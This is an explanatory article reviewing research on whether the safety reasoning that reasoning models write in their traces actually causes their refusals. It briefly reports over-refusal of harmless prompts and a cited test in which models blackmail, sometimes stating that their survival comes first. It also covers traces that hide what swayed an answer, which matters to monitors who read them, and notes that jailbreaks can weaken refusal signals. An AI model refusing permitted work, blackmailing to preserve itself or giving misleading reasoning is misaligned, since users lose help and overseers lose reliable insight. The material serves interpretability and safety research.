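# Does Stated Safety Reasoning Cause Reasoning Models to Refuse?

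## What the question is and how it can be tested

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the part meant for the user the final answer. Developers built these models mainly for mathematics, science and programming, where extra working raises accuracy, but people also ask them for help with fraud, drugs and weapons. A reasoning model often responds to such a request by writing a few sentences that weigh it against a safety rule, and then declining. Those sentences may not be what caused the refusal, because a model can learn to write reasons without using them. Whether they did matters to developers who train models to reason about safety because they expect the reasoning to improve the decisions, and to people who monitor models by reading traces in the hope of spotting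 a harmful answer before it arrives.

### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. A reasoning model generates its reasoning trace in the same way, with markers to show where the trace ends and the final answer begins.

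Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the trace changes where a refusal can come from. An ordinary chat model starts its reply straight after the prompt, so whatever makes it begin with "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can" must already have happened. In a reasoning model, the outcome could be determined at the start of the trace, partway through it, or at the transition from trace to answer.

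They print a short example from GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the user asks for help setting up an illegal drug laboratory. The trace restates the request, classes it as "disallowed content" and repeats that it is "definitely disallowed". It then names a policy on "Illicit behavior", gives some wording for it, states that the substance is a drug, and ends with "So the request is disallowed. Must refuse." The final answer is a one-line apology.

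The model gives its verdict in the second sentence of the trace and names the policy only in the fourth. The rule as the model recites it ends with the manufacture of weapons, which does not quite fit the case, and the remark about the drug reads like an attempt to cover the mismatch. We can't tell from the trace whether the model decided first and then looked for a rule or knew the rule well enough to recognise the case at once, since either could produce this order.

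### How a model learns to cite policy

GPT-OSS-20B writes this way because OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, a method the company introduced for its o-series reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the procedure starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness but not for safety, and continues with the following steps.

1. OpenAI puts the text of the relevant safety policy into the model's instructions, gives it prompts on safety topics, and collects the traces and answers it writes. With the policy in view, the traces refer to it.
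2. A judge, which is another model with access to the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then strips the policy text out of the instructions.
3. The model trains on what remains, learning to reproduce the trace and the answer from the request alone. This is supervised fine-tuning. Since the policy is no longer in view, the model has to absorb its content in order to write traces that cite it.
4. Reinforcement learning follows. The model answers further prompts, the policy-aware judge supplies a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

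People write the policies, but nobody has to write or label the example answers.

OpenAI argues that the method addresses two problems with earlier models. Those models had to respond at once, without time to think through a borderline request. They had also never seen the rules, and had to infer them from examples labelled according to them. A model that knows the rules and has time to apply them should, on this view, judge more accurately which requests to refuse.

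The company's sample trace from its o1 model makes the idea look plausible. A user requests untraceable payment methods in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes the request, calls it "disallowed or borderline disallowed", turns to the policy, notes that the business might be lawful although hiding from the police suggests otherwise, and refuses. The model does more weighing here than in the drug-laboratory trace. But the decoding probably mattered most, since a model has little basis for refusing a message it has not understood. A model may therefore need its trace to understand a request even when the policy argument in that trace has no effect on whether it refuses.

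The supervised stage also doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on the argument. A model could reproduce the training examples by learning to apply the policy, or it could learn to predict refusals from the request alone and learn separately what kind of paragraph usually comes before one. Both would fit the examples about equally well. The answer may depend even less on the argument in distilled models, which learn by imitating the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in several of the experiments on refusal, learned from about 800,000 samples generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of safety training specific to the smaller model. Results from it may not hold for a model like GPT-OSS-20B.

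### Two ways to be wrong

A model can err by fulfilling a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils (many papers call this attack success rate), and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Each rate means little without the other, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate of zero. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports baseline figures that show this trade-off on prompts chosen to be difficult. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, fulfilled 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled 26.5% of the harmful requests and refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

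The rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal together help show what a policy analysis does. If a model uses the analysis to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, reasoning should lower both rates. If safety-minded text only makes the model more likely to refuse in general, harmful compliance will fall and over-refusal will rise.

Researchers usually use other models to grade answers. Ri and colleagues use a vote among four safety classifiers to decide whether an answer is a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help. Both teams grade only the final answer. If they included the trace, one that discussed refusing at length could count as a refusal even when the final answer complied.

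### Three accounts of the policy analysis

A prompt can affect a reasoning model's answer in two ways. It can affect the answer directly, because the model still has the prompt in view when it writes the answer and can respond to it whatever the trace contains. It can also affect the trace, which in turn affects the answer. Three hypotheses about refusal differ over which of these paths mainly determines whether the model refuses, and over what in the trace influences the answer.

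One possibility is that the model's policy analysis determines whether it refuses. The model would compare the request with a rule in its reasoning trace, and the sentences that apply the rule would cause it to refuse or comply.

Another possibility is that the trace affects whether the model refuses, but through something other than its safety argument. The effect might come from an opening phrase that steers the model toward refusing or complying, a restatement that makes the request sound worse or milder, or a statement such as "must refuse" that would work as well without any reasons.

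*The trace is only a post-hoc justification, in the strict sense.* After the model reads the prompt, its internal state already determines whether it refuses. The same state also produces a trace that fits that decision, which is why the trace and the answer agree.

Experimenters can resample a reasoning trace (have the model generate it again many times), cut it short, replace it, or insert text that contradicts the expected outcome. The hypotheses imply different results for these tests.

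| Intervention | The policy analysis decides | The trace matters, but its argument does not | The trace only justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the trace | Outcomes vary where the analyses reach different conclusions | Outcomes vary with wording or framing, even between traces that make the same argument | Outcomes do not depend on which trace the model happens to write |
| Cut it before the policy analysis | Decisions get worse, mainly on borderline requests | Little changes if the influential part survives the cut | Nothing changes, even with the whole trace gone |
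| Replace it | A paraphrase keeps the outcome and a different argument alters it | A paraphrase can alter the outcome, and so can text with no argument in it | Nothing changes |
| Contradict it | The answer follows the new argument, and follows a sound one more often than a silly one | The answer follows the new text's verdict or tone, however poor the reasons | The answer goes against the trace |

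These are pure cases, and there is no reason to expect one of them to hold for every request and every model. The prompt alone may determine whether a model refuses a flagrantly harmful request, while the decision on a borderline request may remain undetermined for several sentences of reasoning. Two models with different training may also differ on the same request.

The two paths are also measurable, at least in principle. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, do it for multiple-choice questions to which they add a hint, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. Write x for the plain question and x′ for the question with the hint, c for the trace the model writes in response to x, and c′ for the one it writes in response to x′. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaging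 over questions:

- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c), which adds the hint and holds the trace fixed
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c), which holds the question fixed and swaps in the trace that the hint produced

The same test would work for refusals, with p as the probability of refusal and the traces swapped between a harmful request and a similar harmless one. If the model still refuses the harmful request when it is followed by the harmless request's trace, the direct path is strong. The indirect effect includes the influence of everything in the trace, so a large value would be evidence against the view that the trace merely justifies the refusal, but it wouldn't show that the policy argument caused the refusal.

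### What earlier tests of stated reasoning found

Work on this problem predates reasoning models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models' answers shifted while their explanations didn't mention the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut, corrupted and reworded a model's stated reasoning, and found that its effect depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on grade-school science.

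Results for models trained specifically to reason also vary. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had swayed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own tests of twelve open-weight models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. But a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects from traces that never mentioned the professor, so the hint had influenced the reasoning, which in turn influenced the answer. Much of the literature on "faithfulness" measures only whether a trace gives a full account of its causes, which is a separate question from whether the trace has effects.

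How closely the written reasoning tracks a model's internal progress towards an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the final answer from the internals of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each point as the models worked through multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly call for recall, the answer could be extracted from early in the trace, while the text still read as if the model had not decided. On graduate-level science questions, the internal signal and the written reasoning progressed more closely together, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Refusals could resemble either kind of question. Recognising a request for a drug laboratory looks like recall, whereas deciding about the payment-methods request looks more like a problem to work through.

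### The logic of resampling

When a model runs twice on the same prompt, its weights and activations (the vectors of numbers it computes at each token) are the same until the prompt ends. Apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, the runs can differ only because the tokens that follow are sampled at random. So if some traces from a prompt reliably lead to refusal and others to compliance, the sampled tokens caused the difference.

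The model samples its final answer randomly, as it does its trace, so an experiment has to separate the variation that each introduces. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace. They compared the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers that share a trace.

Their toy example illustrates the comparison. Suppose a prompt has two traces, with four answers sampled from each. After trace A the model always refuses, which scores 0, and after trace B it always complies, which scores 1. The eight scores average 0.5 and each is 0.5 away from that average, so the standard deviation given the prompt is 0.5. The scores within each trace are identical, so the standard deviation given the trace is 0, and knowing the trace removes all uncertainty about whether the model will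 refuse. If each trace instead led to two refusals and two compliances, both standard deviations would be 0.5. The trace would then make no difference, and the outcome would depend on random sampling as the model writes its answer.

The method cannot identify which feature of the tokens was responsible. Trace A may cite a policy where trace B does not, but it may also open differently, run shorter and describe the user in harsher terms, and the method measures the combined effect of all these differences. Resampling from a prefix helps locate the influence within the trace. The experimenter holds the first sentence fixed and has the model generate the rest many times, then does the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The decision has settled once the outcomes stop varying. The influence of a sentence could still come from properties other than the argument it makes.

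A lack of variation does not prove that the prompt settled the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model might decide during the trace and still reach the same decision every time. The standard deviation would be zero in either case. Resampling is therefore most informative on prompts where a model's decision varies, which are not typical of the requests it receives.

Models also repeat themselves. If a sentence is deleted and the model continues from that point, the same thought may reappear a few sentences later, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by resampling until an idea stays out of the trace altogether. They applied the method to test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, sometimes after writing that their own survival comes first. Removing the statements about survival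 hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. This clearly shows that a stated reason can have almost no influence on the action it is supposed to explain, even when other parts of the trace do, though the experiment tested blackmail rather than refusal.

### Cutting and inserting

Truncation stops a trace early and makes the model answer from what is left. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the model did not need the missing text to reach it. Lanham and colleagues truncated traces after every sentence and treated any reasoning after the answer stopped changing as post hoc.

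Truncation and resampling both start from a prefix of the reasoning, but truncation shows what the model would answer immediately, while resampling shows what it would answer after reasoning further. A model could comply when cut off after two sentences and still refuse in nearly every full trace. Truncation also removes only the written analysis, and the model may still apply what it has learned about the policy in its internal computation. In that case, an unchanged answer shows that the model did not need to write the argument down, but the policy may still have affected the answer.

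Insertion puts the experimenter's text into the trace as if the model had written it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein and the expected names on the other lists appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted an instruction in the trace to leave out the expected name, together with a reason. Since the question stayed the same, any change in the list was due to the planted text. When the reason was absurd (hatred of humans), DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected name in only 26.4% of its lists. When the reason sounded sensible, it kept the name in 43.6%. The worse reason had the larger effect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if an argument's effect depended on its quality. However, the absurd version was also more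 emphatic, with capital letters and a repeated command. When asked afterwards why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the absurd reason about 5% of the time.

Text in a trace can therefore control an answer, but this doesn't show that the text a model writes for itself usually does. The effect of an insertion also depends heavily on how natural the text is. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had far larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail entirely. A failed insertion is thus only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't affect the answer, since the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit. A successful insertion may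 work more because it is a blunt command than because of any argument it contains.

### Why a probe shows only correlation

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, here a coming refusal, from a model's activations. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen case of compliance. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a probe on activations from the reasoning trace predicted whether the final answer would be safe better than people or GPT-4.1 did by reading the trace.

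A probe can predict refusal accurately even if the model has not yet decided whether to refuse. Suppose the probe detects only that a request concerns drugs. If the model refuses most such requests, the probe will score well, even if every refusal depends on reasoning the model has yet to write. The activations may also contain information that the model doesn't use. And if the internal state does lean towards refusal, it may act through the trace, by making the model more likely to write an analysis that then determines the outcome. Ri and colleagues note that an early signal in their own probes is not in itself a fault, because some requests are clear enough for a model to get right immediately. To find out whether a signal has any effect, an experimenter has to change either the trace that follows it or the activations themselves.

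## What a model's internal state shows before it starts reasoning

Once a reasoning model has read a prompt, its activations predict fairly accurately whether it will refuse. This is one of the better reasons to suspect that the policy analysis in the trace is a post-hoc justification. In the most detailed experiment, Ri and colleagues trained probes on the very start of the trace.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

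The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) and two pools of prompts. The harmful pool contained 2,000 disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection and 500 prompts from FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety. The benign pool contained 6,750 harmless prompts from five datasets, most of them designed to look suspicious enough to trigger refusals.

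Each model answered every prompt once. The researchers counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of their four safety classifiers agreed that it was one. They recorded the activations in the model's last layer at the first token of the reasoning trace, reduced these vectors to their 100 main dimensions of variation, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would count as a refusal. They scored the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

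Within each pool, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers, ranged from 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%.

By this point the model has already sampled one token of its trace, which might reveal the outcome, so Ri and colleagues trained a second classifier on the text of that token alone. The table gives AUROC for both pools together. Pooling raises the scores a little because distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones also helps.

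| Model | Probe on activations | Classifier given only the first token's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The first word carries almost no information, except for a little in GPT-OSS-20B. The probe must be using something the model computed from the prompt.

### How the signal changes through the prompt and the trace

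To find where the signal arises, the researchers trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. Prediction was weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. Some of this is unavoidable because a model reads from left to right, so its activations halfway through a request can't reflect the second half, which may contain the harmful part. But the late improvement shows that the signal is present before the model writes anything.

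Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers lie at each point in the trace. They numbered positions from 0 (the first token) to 99 (the last), so that traces of different lengths could be compared, and computed

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

μ_R(t) is the average activation vector at position t among traces that end in refusal, and μ_C(t) is the same average for traces that end in compliance. The numerator is the squared distance between the two averages, and the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the two groups. J is therefore large when the groups are far apart relative to the variation within them.

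In all four models, J starts high, falls through the body of the trace, and rises again at the end. Five other models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

The low J scores in the middle of the traces are equally compatible with a decision that persists unchanged and one that the model reopens. J divides the squared distance between the groups' average activations by the variance. At the first token, the model is doing much the same thing in every trace, so the activations vary little. By the middle, it may be decoding a cipher in one trace and listing chemicals in another, so the variance is higher. If the squared distance stays at 4 while the variance rises from 8 to 40, J falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the groups are no closer together. J also counts variance in every direction, so a strong signal confined to one direction can still give a low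 score.

### Why a predictable outcome may still be undecided

The probe may be detecting how harmful a request looks. It must be doing more than separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because the pools were scored separately and a probe that did only that would score 0.5 on a pool where every request is harmful. But requests within a pool still differ in topic, explicitness and source. In separate baseline tests, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts from one dataset (OR-Bench), 42.9% from another (FalseReject) and only 3.0% from a third (CoCoNot). Given those rates and the number of prompts from each dataset, a classifier that used only a prompt's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 on the three together. That is well below Ri and colleagues' results but clearly above chance.

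Superficial cues can make a probe much more accurate than that. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that classify prompts as malicious or benign. The probes were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the altered prompts as malicious. Their accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero on unfamiliar datasets.

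Those probes predicted the type of prompt rather than refusal, and Ri and colleagues' pools are harder because the harmless prompts are full of alarming words. Still, their text control used only the first token of the trace, not the prompt, so it doesn't show how well the prompt's wording alone would predict refusal. Ri and colleagues also didn't report testing the probe on a dataset that wasn't used to train it.

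Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, explains why such a baseline matters. The prompt determines the activations that follow it, so a probe at the end of the prompt can't find information that the prompt didn't contain. It can only show that the model has made some of that information easy to read. Sion's experiment looked for traces of the option a model had not chosen in a symbolic puzzle. The probe on activations got 2.0% of matched pairs right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

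Even if a probe predicts refusal accurately before the model starts reasoning, the trace could still affect the outcome. Suppose a model refuses one prompt in 90% of runs and another in 10%. A probe that scores the first prompt above the second, and uses no other information, has an AUROC of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 90%, about as good as the figures Ri and colleagues report. Yet each prompt leads to both outcomes, and which one occurs in a given run could depend entirely on the trace. Their probe experiment had one answer per prompt, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which each prompt always leads to the same outcome.

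Measuring a probe's AUROC at successive points in the trace, among several runs of the same prompt, would show when the outcome becomes predictable from the reasoning rather than from the request. Activations at the end of the prompt don't differ between runs, so a probe there has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within a single prompt, however well it does across prompts. A probe placed later can do better only by using what the model has written since the runs diverged. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the trace removes much of the variation in outcomes, which is evidence that the trace has an effect on prompts like these. Ri and colleagues' truncation experiments bear on how early in the trace that effect occurs.

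Other tasks also provide direct evidence that a highly predictable answer can remain easy to change. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five ordinary chat models' answers to yes-or-no questions from their internal state just before they reasoned. The probes were almost perfect on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, with AUROCs from 0.988 to 1.000. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers changed in every model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis usually left the answer unchanged, so the models didn't need their reasoning to answer, but they often followed misleading reasoning when it was there.

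The same probes did worse on logical deduction, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. So a probe's high score before the reasoning trace may partly reflect how easy the questions are. By analogy, a probe should predict refusal very well on obviously harmful requests and less well on requests that take reasoning to judge, but an average over all requests would not show this difference.

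Cox and colleagues think their probes detect a general concept, such as "implausible", from which the model's answer follows. They doubt that a model has a dedicated internal signal for the answer to a particular question. For refusal, the general concept might be "harmful".

### Recognising harm and forming a refusal

A model can represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined chat models that answer without a reasoning trace. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markup that a chat system adds after the request. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to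 refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped there with accepted harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though that direction makes models refuse in ordinary use. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) seem to weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

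A probe at the end of a prompt could therefore be detecting either signal, and in reasoning models the two are hard to separate there. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between a harm direction and a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B. At the end of the request, it was 0.977, where 1 means that the two directions are the same. This doesn't prove that the model treats harm and refusal as one thing. The paper notes that the comparison is close to circular, because most of the harmful requests are also the refused ones, so the two directions come from overlapping sets of examples. Within the trace, where the directions are less entangled, the similarity fell to 0.49.

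The same study ran a small test of whether the outcome is fixed before reasoning starts. Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning trace with an analysis that made harmless requests sound incriminating, and the model refused all seven. For these requests, the model's state after reading the prompt had not determined whether it would refuse. Seven cases from one model can't establish a rate, however, and the analysis came from outside the model.

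Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tracked concern and refusal over time on medical requests. They studied Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose chat model with no reasoning trace. A second model translated its activations into short English descriptions, one for each token, which the researchers call the model's "thoughts". The second model had learned to write descriptions from which a third model could reconstruct the activations. A judge model then labelled each description as neutral, as expressing a safety concern or as an explicit refusal.

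The researchers gave Gemma 20 unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other 6. Descriptions of its activations while it was still reading mentioned safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and for none of the harmless questions. They mentioned the same concerns for the unsafe requests it later complied with, so the concerns didn't distinguish those requests from the ones it refused.

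Refusal language appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but for all 14 once the model was writing its answer. It never appeared for the 6 requests the model fulfilled. Hauke and colleagues conclude that recognising danger and deciding to refuse are separate events, and that the refusal forms as the model generates its answer.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With only six fulfilled requests, the difference between 5 of 14 and 0 of 6 is not statistically significant, but it may well be real, in which case some refusals were already detectable during reading. When descriptions of the activations contain refusal language while a model writes "I cannot help", they may simply reflect the words it is writing. The translations also come from a single layer and may include information from the translating model itself rather than from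 Gemma.

In the experiment, Gemma always generated its most probable next token, with no random sampling, so each prompt could lead to only one answer. In that sense, the prompt fixed the outcome before the first word, even where no refusal language was visible. The experiment can therefore show when a refusal becomes readable, which may be later than when it becomes inevitable.

The six fulfilled requests matter most for interpreting Ri and colleagues' probe. If reasoning models resemble Gemma in this respect, some of the early signal is recognition of harm, which makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. However, harm alone can't easily explain all of an AUROC of 0.84 or more when every request is harmful. The probe probably detects both apparent harm and a leaning towards refusal, in proportions that nobody has measured.

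### Changing a choice before the model explains it

Changing the activations directly can show whether an early signal has any effect. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a different decision, whether to call an external tool or reply without one.

The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first token of the trace, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and rose back to almost 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

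For the intervention, they averaged the activations just before the trace separately for prompts that led to a tool call and prompts that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this vector pushes the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They tried both on 100 prompts for each model, benchmark and direction. They report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of choices overall. The rates with the strongest steering were as follows.

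| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect is not just a result of disturbing the model.

The traces often gave reasons for the new choice. In one case a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it noted the mismatch, reasoned that the user must have wanted the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals and categorized the changes. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those were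 based on invented facts, settings or intentions.

By contrast, the judges classified 18 of Qwen3-4B's 27 prevented tool calls on the same benchmark as inflated deliberation, meaning more hedging and repeated checking. One trace, much of it about whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, grew to nearly three times its original length and ended with the conclusion that the request was incomplete. In that case, the reasoning could have led the model to its new choice.

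The method can't show whether the trace produced the new choice or only justified one the model had already made. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the trace, but they added it at every token the model generated, so they altered the trace as well as the state before it. One of their results suggests that the altered trace may have produced the new choice. With strong steering on When2Call, Qwen3-4B flipped towards a tool call 62% of the time when it reasoned first, but 29% when it answered without reasoning. If the trace only justified an earlier choice, there would be no obvious reason for steering to work twice as well with a trace. Longer outputs do give the vector more tokens to act on, which could explain some of the gap.

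Steering may also fail on reasoning models. Cox and colleagues flipped many answers in their chat models but had little success with the one reasoning model they tried, even though a probe could predict some of its answers in advance. A cleaner experiment would add the steering vector only while the model reads the prompt, then let it reason without steering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) use another method to separate steering's direct effect on refusal from its effect through the reasoning trace. They steer once with the trace held fixed and again with the model free to rewrite it.

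## How the opening sentences of the trace affect refusal

On some requests, the first sentence a reasoning model writes determines whether it will refuse, before it has mentioned any rule. Most of the evidence comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who resampled the traces and answers of four open-weight models. Three are distilled models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B), and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is the only one whose developer used deliberative alignment.

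### How much depends on which trace the model writes

The 1,946 prompts came from five benchmarks of harmful and borderline requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of these that the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this experiment. Each model produced up to 25 answers per prompt, from five traces with five answers each.

The StrongREJECT score combines a judge model's verdict on refusal with its ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

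score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, so one of the four models graded its own answers along with everyone else's. Its scores on a sample of 200 answers were close to those of GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge, but the study had no second scoring method.

Let s_i be all the scores for prompt i, and s_ij the scores of the answers that followed trace j. With n prompts, k_i traces for prompt i, and σ for the standard deviation, the two quantities to compare are:

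- given the prompt: (1/n) Σ_i σ(s_i)
- given the trace: (1/n) Σ_i (1/k_i) Σ_j σ(s_ij)

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation given the prompt | Standard deviation given the trace | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

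Part of each drop in standard deviation comes from the way it is calculated. Suppose a model writes five answers for each of five traces and complies in just one of the 25, through chance in writing that answer. The standard deviation across all 25 answers is 0.196. It is 0.4 within the trace that has the compliant answer and 0 within each of the other four, so the average within a trace is 0.08. That is a drop of 59%, even though the trace had no effect.

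This explanation cannot account for the size of GPT-OSS-20B's drop or for the results on many individual prompts. In one case, a user asked the Llama model for a lesson in identity theft, and the model answered ten times from each of five traces. Only the choice of trace can explain why it complied all ten times after two of the traces and refused all ten times after the other three.

The figure of 0.003 means that GPT-OSS-20B's answer almost always follows its trace. This is less surprising given that a complete trace includes the model's verdict, often in a line like "Must refuse". The result therefore shows that the answer follows the verdict, but not that the reasons produced the verdict. GPT-OSS-20B also started from only 0.045, meaning that on most prompts its outcome hardly varied, whichever trace it wrote.

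### When the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the outcome settles by lengthening the prefix one sentence at a time and sampling ten new continuations from each prefix. They did this only for the Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers chose prompts on which the trace clearly made the difference, with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the trace. If one trace in five leads to compliance and the other four to refusal, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a prompt with five finished traces could qualify only if they split three to two. Because GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation given the prompt was 0.045, no more than about a tenth of its prompts can have reached 0.43. The researchers drew 32 of the qualifying prompts at random for each model.

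In the Llama model, the variation between continuations fell sharply near the start of the trace and stayed low. On many prompts it was gone after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace, so later sentences still affected whether the model refused. But Ri and colleagues, who didn't select prompts in this way, found that GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace.

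Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may partly explain the contrast. A model that learns by imitating traces could learn to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't affect its answer, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its reasoning. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in size (8 billion and 20 billion parameters), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

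The two models were also tested on different prompts, because a prompt qualified for a model's set only if that model sometimes refused it and sometimes complied. The published examples for the Llama model are requests for help with identity theft, a fake news story meant to cause panic, and an invented scandal about Donald Trump. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are requests for phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, a description of someone using a discriminatory term, and a social media post against surrogacy. Whether to refuse is much less clear for the GPT-OSS-20B examples. That model may have taken longer to settle because there was more to consider, and the Llama model might also have taken longer on the same requests.

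### The identity-theft example

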